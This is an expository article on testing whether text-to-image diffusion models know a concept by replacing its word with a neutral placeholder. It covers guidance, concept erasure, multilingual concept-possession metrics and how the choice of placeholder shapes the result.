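# Testing whether a text-to-image model knows a concept by swapping its word for a neutral placeholder

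## How a text-to-image model turns a prompt into images

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Suppose someone types "a photo of an okapi". The okapi is a forest relative of the giraffe, brown with striped hindquarters. The model returns a plausible brown animal with striped legs. Does the model know what an okapi is?

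A single image is weak evidence that a model knows a concept, because the model returns an image for any prompt. Replacing "okapi" with a made-up word would still produce an image, quite possibly of an animal, and a model that only loosely associates "okapi" with African wildlife could produce hooves and stripes by luck. A single wrong image is also weak evidence that the model doesn't know the concept. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) generated 500 images for each of 25 concepts and counted how often an image classifier included the right label in its top five guesses. An unmodified model scored close to 100 percent for most of the concepts. It scored about 60 percent for "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells), so a single request for an oboe fails this check about two times in five, even though the model usually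 passes.

The question therefore concerns the whole range of images that a prompt can produce. In *TRACE*, Carter (2025) counts a model as knowing a concept if the concept's word significantly changes that range, compared with the same prompt using a neutral placeholder such as "object". Following the okapi prompt through a model shows what this comparison measures.

### From words to vectors

This research often tests Stable Diffusion, a family of models openly released from 2022 onwards. Its software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may be split into several. Carter's formulas treat the concept word as a single token, though a footnote allows a set of tokens or their average for longer names. The software then adds a start token at the front and pads the end with copies of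 an end-of-text token, up to a fixed length. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives that length as 76, so a five-word prompt is mostly padding.

The text encoder, a network, then turns the tokens into a list of vectors, one per token. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In this encoder, each vector can depend only on its own token and the ones before it. The vector for "okapi" is therefore also influenced by "a photo of an", while the vector for the start token is the same for every prompt. The end-of-text tokens come last, so their vectors can carry the meaning of the whole prompt.

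### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it makes an image by starting from random noise and removing noise in many steps. It does this on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder later expands into pixels. In training, the developers take the latent $x_0$ of a real picture and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

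The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at $t=0$, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0 at $t=T$, where it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $C$. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the squared error between its prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C)$ and the true noise.

Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_T$. At each step the network predicts the noise, and a fixed rule called the sampler uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. The sampler in most of Yi and colleagues' experiments was DDIM, with 50 steps. It first works out what the finished latent would be if the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ were exactly right, and then mixes a smaller amount of that same noise back in:

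$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

The sequence from $x_T$ down to $x_0$ is the denoising trajectory. The estimate $\hat x_0$ is blurry early in the trajectory, and repeated small corrections sharpen it. Yi and colleagues found that the first steps determine the overall shape of the picture and the later ones fill in details such as texture.

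The word "okapi" affects all this through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network. Each location in the latent supplies a query vector, and each token of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. With $\phi(x_t)$ for the image features and $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ for matrices fixed in training,

$$Q = W_Q\,\phi(x_t),\quad K = W_K C,\quad V = W_V C,\qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

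where $d$ is the dimension of the image features. For one location, the layer multiplies the query with every token's key, which gives one score per token. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the sum of the value vectors in those proportions. Where an animal's leg is forming, the key for "okapi" might score highly, and its value would then bring in whatever training has attached to the word (stripes, with luck). In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt has no other route into the picture.

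The weights are a poor measure of how much each word matters. Yi and colleagues averaged them over a large set of prompts and found that the start token receives more than nine tenths of the weight, although its vector contains no information about the prompt. They concluded that the start token mainly adjusts the weights on the other tokens.

### Guidance

A network that follows these steps literally tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. Diffusion models usually correct for this with classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the encoded prompt $C$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler uses an exaggerated combination of the two:

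$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The guidance scale is $s$. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it goes beyond that prediction. Up to a scaling factor, the term in brackets approximates the direction in which a small change to the latent would most increase the probability of the prompt given the image. Yi and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5. When they removed the prompt from nearly all 50 steps, the average CLIPScore, which rates how well an image fits its prompt, fell from 31.0 to 16.7.

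Guidance has a direct bearing on the comparison between a concept word $w$ and a placeholder $u$. Write $C_w$ and $C_u$ for the two encoded prompts and take the same noisy latent for both. The empty-prompt terms cancel, and what remains is

$$\hat\epsilon_w - \hat\epsilon_u = s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,C_w) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,C_u)\big]$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, swapping the word changes the prediction at that step 7.5 times as much as it would at a scale of 1. At a scale of 0, swapping any word makes no difference, so by the substitution criterion the model would know no concepts. A finding that a word does or doesn't make a difference therefore applies to the model only at the guidance scale tested.

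### The output distribution

The output distribution, $p(x \mid \text{prompt})$, gives the probability that a model produces each possible image $x$ from a given prompt. With DDIM, the only source of randomness is the starting noise. A number called the random seed determines this noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same image. Each new random seed gives a new sample from $p(x \mid \text{prompt})$. Other samplers also add random noise at every step.

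Nobody can write out this distribution for a real model because there are far too many possible images. Researchers learn about it by sampling, which is why Bui and colleagues made 500 images per concept. With 500 images, the sampling error on a rate of 60 percent is about four percentage points either way.

The choice of sampler affects the distribution of images even when the network's weights stay the same. Yi and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30,000 captions with DDIM and again with a faster sampler, DPM-Solver, in 25 steps. They scored both sets with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. The scores were 13.8 and 14.3. That gap is small, but an experimenter testing for a faint trace of a concept is also looking for a small difference, and could mistake the sampler's effect for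 the word's if they changed samplers between the two prompts. Guidance has a larger influence. A high guidance scale makes the images more typical of the prompt and less varied, so a model might draw okapis in many poses at a scale of 2 and nearly always in profile at 12. A fair comparison keeps the sampler, number of steps and guidance scale fixed and changes only the word.

### Concept erasure

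What a model knows became a practical question when researchers began trying to remove concepts from models. Models trained on images from the web can imitate living artists, depict private individuals and produce explicit material. A developer can filter the training data and retrain the model, but according to Carter, retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 GPU hours. Filters on finished images take little compute, but users can often get around them. Concept erasure is an attempt to edit a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities.

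As Bui and colleagues describe the field, most methods share one principle, which is to make the model respond to the unwanted concept as it would to something neutral. In the notation used here, with $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones, a typical method looks for the $\theta'$ that minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, C_w) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, C_u)\big\|^2 + \big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, C_n) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, C_n)\big\|^2$$

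The first term pulls the edited model's prediction for the concept word towards the original model's prediction for the neutral target. The second keeps the edited model's prediction for a neutral prompt $n$ close to the original model's, to protect against general damage. Other methods achieve a similar effect by editing the cross-attention layers.

Bui and colleagues erased "English Springer", a breed of spaniel, using the empty prompt as the target. The classifier then found the breed in none of the images. The model also got worse at generating closely related breeds, but most unrelated concepts were almost unaffected.

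That erasure succeeded by the usual standard. But the edited model still returned a picture for every request, and it had been trained only to map one name to something else. It may have lost the breed or just the connection between the breed and its name, and a detection rate of zero is compatible with either. Carter wrote the definition of knowing with this problem in mind. Complete erasure, by Carter's standard, requires that the model have no distinguishable representation of the concept at any point in generation, so a change in the pictures is not enough.

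### Which generators work this way

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model, and in late September 2026 it ranked last of 165 entries on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, many of the top systems now use flow matching or rectified flow, which are close relatives of diffusion. A flow model typically predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy latent should move towards a picture, whereas a classic diffusion model predicts noise. Flow models also start from random noise and generate in steps, so there is still a trajectory to examine.

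The labels "diffusion" and "flow matching" overlap in practice. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the company's model, fifth on that leaderboard, as diffusion-based and trained with a flow-matching loss. Black Forest Labs' announcement, *FLUX 3*, lists its newest model under "multimodal flow models". *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) covers slightly older open models, and classes Qwen-Image as diffusion and FLUX.1-dev as flow matching.

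OpenAI's generators held the top three places, and they probably work differently. OpenAI (2025) described the image generation built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL·E, which was a diffusion model. An autoregressive generator produces an image as a sequence of pieces, each drawn from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the pieces so far, much as a language model produces text. Abraham and colleagues also class the later GPT Image models as autoregressive. But OpenAI declined to specify whether Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported, and the model section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* doesn't specify the architecture either. For Nano Banana 2, the architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card states only that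 the model builds on Gemini 3 Flash. Some models are hybrids, such as the "autoregressive diffusion" model in *Qwen-Image-HD* (2026).

Comparing output distributions works for all of these, since it requires only prompts and the resulting images. Following the difference from step to step requires a denoising process and access to the intermediate latents, which companies selling images through a website do not normally provide.

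With the newest products, comparing outputs may test more than the image model. Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws, according to The Next Web, so a good picture of an okapi might draw more on a web page than on the model's weights. Its successor, Images 2.6, lets developers set how much the model plans a scene in advance, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). For such products, $p(x \mid \text{prompt})$ describes the entire system, so testing the image model alone would require turning off search and keeping the planning setting fixed.

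## What it means for the model to know a concept

Under Carter's definition, a model knows the concept word $w$ if the word significantly changes the output distribution, and does not know it if replacing $w$ with a neutral placeholder $u$ gives approximately the same distribution. The definition also includes complete erasure, a stronger condition than not knowing, in which no distinguishable representation of $w$ remains at any point in generation.

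The first two parts concern finished pictures, while the third also covers the intermediate latents and the network's internal vectors. A model can therefore stop knowing a word without meeting the standard for complete erasure. For example, its text encoder might still turn "okapi" and "object" into quite different vectors, but a later layer cancels the difference before it reaches the picture.

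### Turning the definition into a test

Carter states all this in words. To make a test of it, take a set $R$ of prompt templates with a gap in them, such as "a photo of one ___ in a forest". For a template $r$, let $r_w$ be the prompt with the concept word in the gap and $r_u$ the same prompt with the placeholder. If $D$ is some distance between distributions, the effect of the word in that template is

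$$\Delta_\theta(r) = D\big(p_\theta(x\mid r_w),\; p_\theta(x\mid r_u)\big)$$

and one reasonable reading is that the model knows $w$ if the average effect exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\Delta_\theta(r) > \tau$$

Complete erasure requires the difference to be zero for every template and for everything the network computes while generating the image. The network's internal state $h_t$ must have the same distribution under $r_w$ as under $r_u$ at every step $t$.

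Most of the symbols in these formulas stand for choices that Carter leaves open, such as the set of prompts. The word "okapi" supplies nearly all the information about what to draw in "a photo of an okapi", but much less in "an okapi, a brown forest relative of the giraffe with striped legs", because a model never trained on the word could draw a decent okapi from the rest of the sentence. A test with many prompts of the second kind would understate what the model knows. Taking the average is also a choice, since one could instead count the word as known if it has a large effect in any single template. In the experiments on everyday objects, Carter used 200 prompts per object, built on "a photo of a" with simple variations in context, plus plurals and synonyms.

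The result also depends on the distance used to compare the two sets of pictures. Suppose that "okapi" and "animal" gave the same mix of species in the same poses, but the "okapi" pictures were always slightly warmer in colour. There could be almost no overlap between the sets under a distance based on raw pixels, but there would be no difference under one based on the species in each picture.

"Significantly" should mean more than statistical significance, because any real difference becomes statistically significant once the sample is large enough, and replacing "a" with "the" probably makes some real difference. A useful threshold needs a minimum effect size, and a natural yardstick is how much the images change under a rewording that shouldn't matter. Saxon and Wang (2023) tested such rewordings in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*. They varied the articles and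 swapped "photograph" for "image", "photo" or "picture", made similar changes in Spanish and Chinese, and found little effect on their scores. Replacing a concept word should change the images clearly more than rewordings like these do.

The tester must also choose the sampler settings, and the guidance scale alone can determine the result, as the case of zero guidance showed. So a claim that a model knows "okapi" is incomplete without the prompts, placeholder, distance measure, threshold and sampler settings.

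In practice, Carter's experiments use a simpler measure than a distance between distributions. For everyday objects, an image classifier counts how many pictures still show the erased object. This count doesn't measure how the rest of the distribution has changed.

### One model or two

The comparison so far takes place inside a single model, and anyone can run it on any model that accepts prompts. When Carter turns to erasure, the requirement changes. The edited model $\theta'$, given the concept word, should produce the same distribution as the original model $\theta$ given the placeholder:

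$$D\big(p_{\theta'}(x\mid r_w),\; p_{\theta}(x\mid r_u)\big) \approx 0$$

The one-model and two-model tests can disagree. Suppose an edit damages a model so badly that it returns a grey square for every prompt. In the edited model, "okapi" and "animal" now give identical results, so by the one-model test it does not know what an okapi is (or anything else). The two-model test reveals the damage, because the original model drew animals for the prompt "animal".

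The opposite disagreement is also possible. An edit could send "okapi" exactly where "animal" used to lead, and by accident change "animal" so that it now gives only cats. The edited model passes the two-model test, yet the two words still have different effects inside it. If $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, as total variation distance does, then

$$D\big(p_{\theta'}(x\mid r_w), p_{\theta'}(x\mid r_u)\big) \;\le\; D\big(p_{\theta'}(x\mid r_w), p_{\theta}(x\mid r_u)\big) + D\big(p_{\theta}(x\mid r_u), p_{\theta'}(x\mid r_u)\big)$$

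The two-model requirement limits the first term on the right. The second term is how much the edit changed the distribution for the placeholder prompt. Carter limits this term with a separate requirement, specificity, under which prompts without the concept word should keep roughly their old distributions. If both terms are at most 0.05, the difference inside the edited model can't exceed 0.10. So an edit that meets both of Carter's requirements also comes close to passing the one-model test.

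The two-model form is older than Carter's paper. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) fits the edited model's distribution for a target such as "Grumpy Cat" to the original model's distribution for an "anchor" such as "cat", and defines both distributions over the whole sequence of noisy images. *SELECT* (2025) gives a general version that also leaves open how to measure the discrepancy between the two models.

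An edited model can match the placeholder perfectly and still draw the concept. Suppose one in a hundred of the original model's pictures for "animal" shows an okapi. To match perfectly, the edited model must keep drawing okapis for one in a hundred "okapi" prompts. A model that never drew one would miss the target by at least 0.01 in total variation. Drawing these okapis is fine if the aim is to make the word uninformative, but it is a flaw if the aim is that no okapi should ever appear.

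*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) takes the second aim. It counts erasure as complete when images for prompts containing the concept's words show "no identifiable visual evidence" of the concept. Neither standard implies the other. An edited model that generated a toaster for every okapi prompt would meet the visual-evidence standard but fail Carter's. The exact match, which occasionally generates an okapi, would meet Carter's standard but fail the visual-evidence one.

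### Concept possession

Saxon and Wang had already proposed a stricter notion of knowing in 2023, to measure how well image models work in languages other than English. They said that a model "possesses" a concept in a language if a simple prompt in that language reliably yields correct pictures of it. They chose 193 concrete nouns, used automatic translation to get each one in seven languages (English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian), and had nine models generate ten images for each noun in each language, with prompts of the form "a photograph of ___".

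Their measures all rest on comparing images as vectors. A feature extractor $F$, here the image half of CLIP, turns each picture into a vector, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Let $I_1,\dots,I_n$ be the images for one noun in one language. Distinctiveness compares them with $m$ images $J_1,\dots,J_m$ that the same model made for other nouns in the same language:

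$$\mathrm{Dt} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\big(F(I_i),F(J_j)\big)$$

The score runs backwards: a high value means that the images look like the model's images for anything else. Self-consistency is the average similarity between different images for the same noun:

$$\mathrm{Sc} = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}\big(F(I_i),F(I_j)\big)$$

Correctness has two versions. The first compares the images with those that the model makes for the same noun in its main training language, $I^{s}_1,\dots,I^{s}_n$. The second compares them with the English word itself, using CLIP's text encoder $F_t$:

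$$\mathrm{Xc} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}\big(F(I_i),F(I^{s}_j)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Wc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_t(\text{word})\cdot F(I_i)$$

Distinctiveness is the measure closest to Carter's test. It is in effect a substitution test that uses another noun, drawn at random, as the placeholder, though an average similarity is a cruder summary than a distance between distributions. Carter's definition includes nothing equivalent to the two correctness scores.

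The table gives Xc, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all the nouns, for five of the nine models. The reference language is English except for CogView 2, which was trained in Chinese.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E Mega | 81 | 65 | 64 | 29 | 32 | 28 | 51 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 34 | 31 | 29 | 37 |
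| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| AltDiffusion m9 | 64 | 59 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 38 | 43 |
| CogView 2 | 37 | 42 | 39 | 62 | 40 | 38 | 42 |

These models date from 2021 and 2022, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Models did best in their training language, and those trained mostly on English did better in languages that use the Latin alphabet than in those that don't. AltDiffusion, which has a text encoder trained on nine languages, had the best average score.

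In the English column, Xc is almost the same as self-consistency because the reference images and the test images come from the same prompt. A model that drew a horse every time for "okapi" would score well. Saxon and Wang added Wc for this reason. In English, DALL-E 2 trails Stable Diffusion 2 by 15 points on Xc, but the two tie on Wc at 27. The most likely explanation is that DALL-E 2's images were more varied but matched the words equally well.

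Saxon and Wang also tried two harder prompts, "a bird using a keyboard in the snow" and "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", in English, Spanish and Japanese. They counted a model as not possessing a concept if its Xc was below 0.5 and its Wc was below 25, and found that models failed to include such concepts in their images. Two prompts are weak evidence for those cut-offs, but the benchmark does at least specify them, whereas Carter's definition has none.

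### Three ways to fail

Saxon and Wang sorted the failures into three kinds, and the substitution test handles each of them differently.

In a nonspecific failure, the pictures have little in common. For the English word "prince", DALL-E 2 returned portraits, pictures of photographs, toys and dogs. A placeholder may produce a similar mix, in which case the substitution test would also indicate that the model doesn't know the word.

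In a specific collision, the model associates a word with the wrong thing. When prompted in Japanese, DALL-E Mini and Mega drew people for "dog" and green landscapes for "airplane". These words clearly affect the images, so by Carter's definition the models know them.

A generic collision gives the same kind of wrong picture for many different words. DALL-E 2 drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye", and several models drew similar outdoor scenes for "dog", "airplane" and "face" in Hebrew. In these cases, the test result depends on the placeholder. Swapping the word for another Hebrew noun makes no difference to the picture. Swapping it for an English placeholder or an empty prompt makes a large difference, but only because the prompt is no longer in Hebrew, not because the model connects the word with eyes.

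Newer models still do this. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) prompted seven models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, for pictures of people from 171 cultures in 14 languages. They measured whether each picture was closer to the average image for the culture named in the prompt or to the average image for the prompt's language. Every model except AltDiffusion leaned strongly towards the language in at least two languages, where "strongly" means falling in the lowest quarter of all pairs of model and language. The effect was also visible in the pictures. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, whichever culture they named, and one Stable Diffusion model put trees in more than 68 percent of its pictures for Finnish prompts.

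Some translation errors in the benchmark made a model appear not to know a concept that it could draw well when prompted correctly. *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that fluent speakers checking the translations found possible errors in 4.7 percent of the Spanish words, 8.8 percent of the Chinese and 12.9 percent of the Japanese. The Japanese prompt for "rock" had asked for rock music, and the Chinese prompt for "table" had asked for a spreadsheet. The correctness score, Xc, could also miss errors. The Japanese prompt for "bike" produced motorcycles, and Xc hardly changed when a better translation produced bicycles.

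The repair work also included a swap experiment. In German, Indonesian and Hebrew, Saxon and colleagues deliberately replaced each noun with a wrong one, then measured how much the pictures improved when they restored the right one. In Indonesian, they prompted for "eye" with *guru* (teacher) and then with *mata* (eye). In languages that a model handled well, the pictures tended to improve more when the correction moved the word's meaning further towards the right one. In languages it handled badly, the link was weak, because a correct word makes little difference when the model barely responds to the language. Unlike Carter's test, this one measures whether swapping the word moves the pictures in the right direction.

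### A response can be wrong

The specific collision is the difficult case for Carter's definition, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we sort the images from two models into okapis, landscapes, and everything else. One model has learned the word "okapi" properly, and the other has tied it to landscapes.

| Model and prompt | Okapi | Other fixed kind | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
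| First model, "okapi" | 0.80 | 0.15 (horse-like animal) | 0.05 |
| First model, "animal" | 0.01 | 0.19 (horse-like animal) | 0.80 |
| Second model, "okapi" | 0 | 0.90 (landscape) | 0.10 |
| Second model, "animal" | 0.01 | 0.10 (landscape) | 0.89 |

The total variation distance between two such lists is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the first model,

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.80-0.01| + |0.15-0.19| + |0.05-0.80|\big) = \tfrac12(0.79+0.04+0.75) = 0.79$$

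and for the second,

$$\tfrac12\big(|0-0.01| + |0.90-0.10| + |0.10-0.89|\big) = \tfrac12(0.01+0.80+0.79) = 0.80$$

The second model never draws an okapi when asked for one, yet it scores slightly higher, so any threshold that counts the first model as knowing the word must also count the second. Sorting images into kinds can hide differences but not create them, so the distances between the full distributions are at least as large as those measured after sorting.

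Real experiments similarly reduce images to counts. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) generate many images for each prompt, run an object detector over them and record how often each thing appears. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, they swapped the verb in prompts such as "a photo of a young person running". "Jogging" produced a woman in roughly 60 percent of images, while "running" produced a man in about 80 percent. The swap had a large effect, much of it on the person's gender rather than on how they moved.

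Such counts depend on the experimenter's method. When Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how image models depict professions, they found women in 20 percent of the images, while the earlier study had reported 32 percent.

### Adding a correctness condition

An obvious repair is to require the word to make correct pictures more likely. Let $T$ be the set of images that really show an okapi. The condition becomes

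$$p_\theta(T\mid r_w) - p_\theta(T\mid r_u) > \tau$$

The first model scores 0.79 and the second −0.01, as we would want. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The image shows an okapi" is one such event, so this score can't exceed the total variation distance. Every word that passes the correctness condition therefore passes Carter's test, if the test uses total variation and the same threshold. The landscape example shows that a word can pass Carter's test and still fail the correctness condition.

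A drawback is that somebody has to decide which images belong in $T$. A good classifier is enough for an okapi, but the decision is harder for most things people ask of image models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *KnowVis* when they built a benchmark of factual correctness. One of their examples is a convex lens focusing parallel rays of light, where a picture can contain a lens and some rays and still get the optics wrong.

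Their main test breaks each of 1,622 prompts into required visual checks, and an image passes only if it passes them all. The judge is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose judgments matched human labels on 94.5 percent of single checks and 88 percent of whole cases. CLIPScore, which uses the same kind of comparison as Saxon and Wang's Wc, barely correlated with the human verdicts. Scientific diagrams are harder to judge than single nouns, so this doesn't invalidate the older scores, but it is a reason not to rely on them for anything subtle.

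Yu and colleagues also found that a wrong picture can have more than one cause. When they rewrote the prompts for 240 cases to spell out the relevant facts, the pass rate rose from 27 to 41 percent. In some of the failures, then, the model could draw the right thing but didn't connect it with the original wording. The rewriting also changed how demanding the instructions were, so the gain is only a rough measure of how often this happened.

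For an unedited model, the correctness condition seems to be the better account of knowing a concept. Few people would say that a model knows what an okapi is if the word "okapi" reliably produces a picture of a meadow.

Erasure is different because the concern is what remains of the concept. Suppose that, given "okapi", an edited model produces no okapis, 60 percent horse-like animals and 40 percent other things, while "animal" still gives 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The correctness score is −0.01, so by that measure the concept is gone. But the total variation distance is 0.41, because the model still associates "okapi" with hoofed animals, which would matter to a developer who wanted no trace of the concept. Carter describes a similar problem with people, where a person's name might still produce someone with similar attributes after a partial edit. Detecting such remnants requires a definition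 based on any response to the word, not only on correct pictures.

The reply is a good one, but a residual response is only a reason to investigate an edited model and doesn't by itself show that the model could still draw an okapi. An editor who had deliberately redirected "okapi" to "horse" would see similar numbers, and the response would then reflect the chosen substitute instead of a remnant of the concept. Comparing the edited model's "okapi" images with the original model's "horse" images would help distinguish the two cases, because they should match closely after a clean redirection but probably wouldn't if the response came from a remnant.

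### Knowledge in language models

Language model researchers have faced the same question, and most of their definitions of knowledge require correctness. In the common behavioural test, a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it correctly completes "The capital of Germany is ___". The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines mastery of a piece of knowledge this way.

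Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may answer "Berlin" to that sentence but "Hamburg" to a rewording of it. Carter's definition has a similar weakness, because it leaves the choice of prompts open. Fierro and colleagues also adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, all but one of which require the proposition to be true. The exception counts whatever is in the model's "knowledge bank", and on its most extreme reading a model knows anything it outputs. Carter's definition is closest to this one, but the comparison is loose because "okapi" is a word, not a statement that could be true or false.

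Other definitions look inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by how often a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be a way of scoring answers with the model. Then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

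which is 1 if every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The score $S$ can be external, computed from the probabilities that the model gives to words, or internal, computed from its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Their internal score came from a simple classifier that they had trained on separate questions. It found more knowledge than any external score did, by 40 percent on average, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions the internal score put the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

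Image models have no ready equivalent of ranking answers, but some internal measures exist. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) treats a model's ignorance of a concept in the prompt as a form of uncertainty, and *EMoE* (2025) estimates such uncertainty from the latents. In one *EMoE* example, translating an English prompt into Finnish raises the estimate sharply. This is consistent with the snowy forests, although a model that firmly associated "okapi" with landscapes might show low uncertainty and still be wrong.

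The language-model result matters more for the second part of Carter's definition, which concludes that a model does not know a word if its pictures do not change. If a language model can hold an answer that never turns up in 1,000 samples, an image model might hold a concept that no longer appears when its word is in the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method can work. The method can steer generation away from a concept the model still holds, or it can destroy the model's ability to produce that concept.

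## Choosing the neutral placeholder

In defining what it means to know a concept, Carter mentions an unknown token or a generic word such as "object" as the placeholder. For erasure, Carter allows a special token with no concept attached to it, or an ordinary word far in meaning from the concept word. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the replacement, usually called an anchor in this literature, as a semantically similar surrogate. In a test of "okapi", the words "object", "teapot" and "giraffe" would each fit one of these descriptions, but the results would mean different things.

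### What each placeholder measures

With an empty prompt as the placeholder, the test measures whether the model responds to the text at all. Without a caption, the network falls back on whatever was common in its training pictures, so almost any prompt will make a large difference. Guidance adds to that difference, because an empty prompt leaves the guidance formula with nothing to exaggerate:

$$\hat\epsilon_u = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big] = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$$

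If the tester empties the whole prompt, the test compares guided images with unguided ones, which tend to differ in sharpness and variety regardless of the concept. Deleting only the concept word avoids this problem but leaves a broken phrase, such as "a photo of an".

A random string is closer to what people usually mean by an unknown word. If the model never learned "okapi", swapping it for random letters should make little difference. But Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, which can have associations of their own.

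The word "object" makes the test slightly stricter, because the concept word has to add something beyond the idea that the picture should show a thing. A model that had learned only that an okapi is an animal would still pass easily. "Object" also suits only some concepts, since "a painting in the style of object" makes no sense as a prompt. Researchers working on concept erasure therefore tend to choose a generic word that fits the concept. For example, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "person" for celebrities and "laptop" for MacBook.

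Using a broader category as the placeholder makes the test stricter. Comparing "okapi" with "animal" shows whether the model knows what sets okapis apart from other animals. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) always uses the broader category as an object's anchor if there is a clear one, and otherwise a clearly different concept of the same kind. This rule leaves open how broad the category should be. An okapi is a hoofed mammal, a mammal and an animal, and the narrower the category, the less the word "okapi" can add.

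A sibling concept, such as "giraffe" for "okapi" or "dog" for "cat", is useful when the tester suspects that a model confuses two particular things. But a difference between the results for the two words doesn't show that the model knows the concept word, because a model that draws meadows for "okapi" would also produce a difference. A small difference is also hard to interpret, because the classifier, rather than the model, may be failing to tell the siblings apart. Bui and colleagues found that the classifier ranked "Clumber spaniel" among its ten most likely labels for 315 of their 500 "English springer" images.

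The placeholder doesn't have to be a word, because anyone with access to the model can feed a vector directly to the image generator. Bui and colleagues' own erasure method learns such a vector as a weighted mixture of encoded words from a list, and the result depends heavily on the list. When ChatGPT supplied words for things resembling the erased object, the search for a replacement for "church" found "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Erasure was weak with such lists. The erased objects were missing from the classifier's top five guesses in only 42 percent of images, compared with 93 percent when the list was ImageNet's classes.

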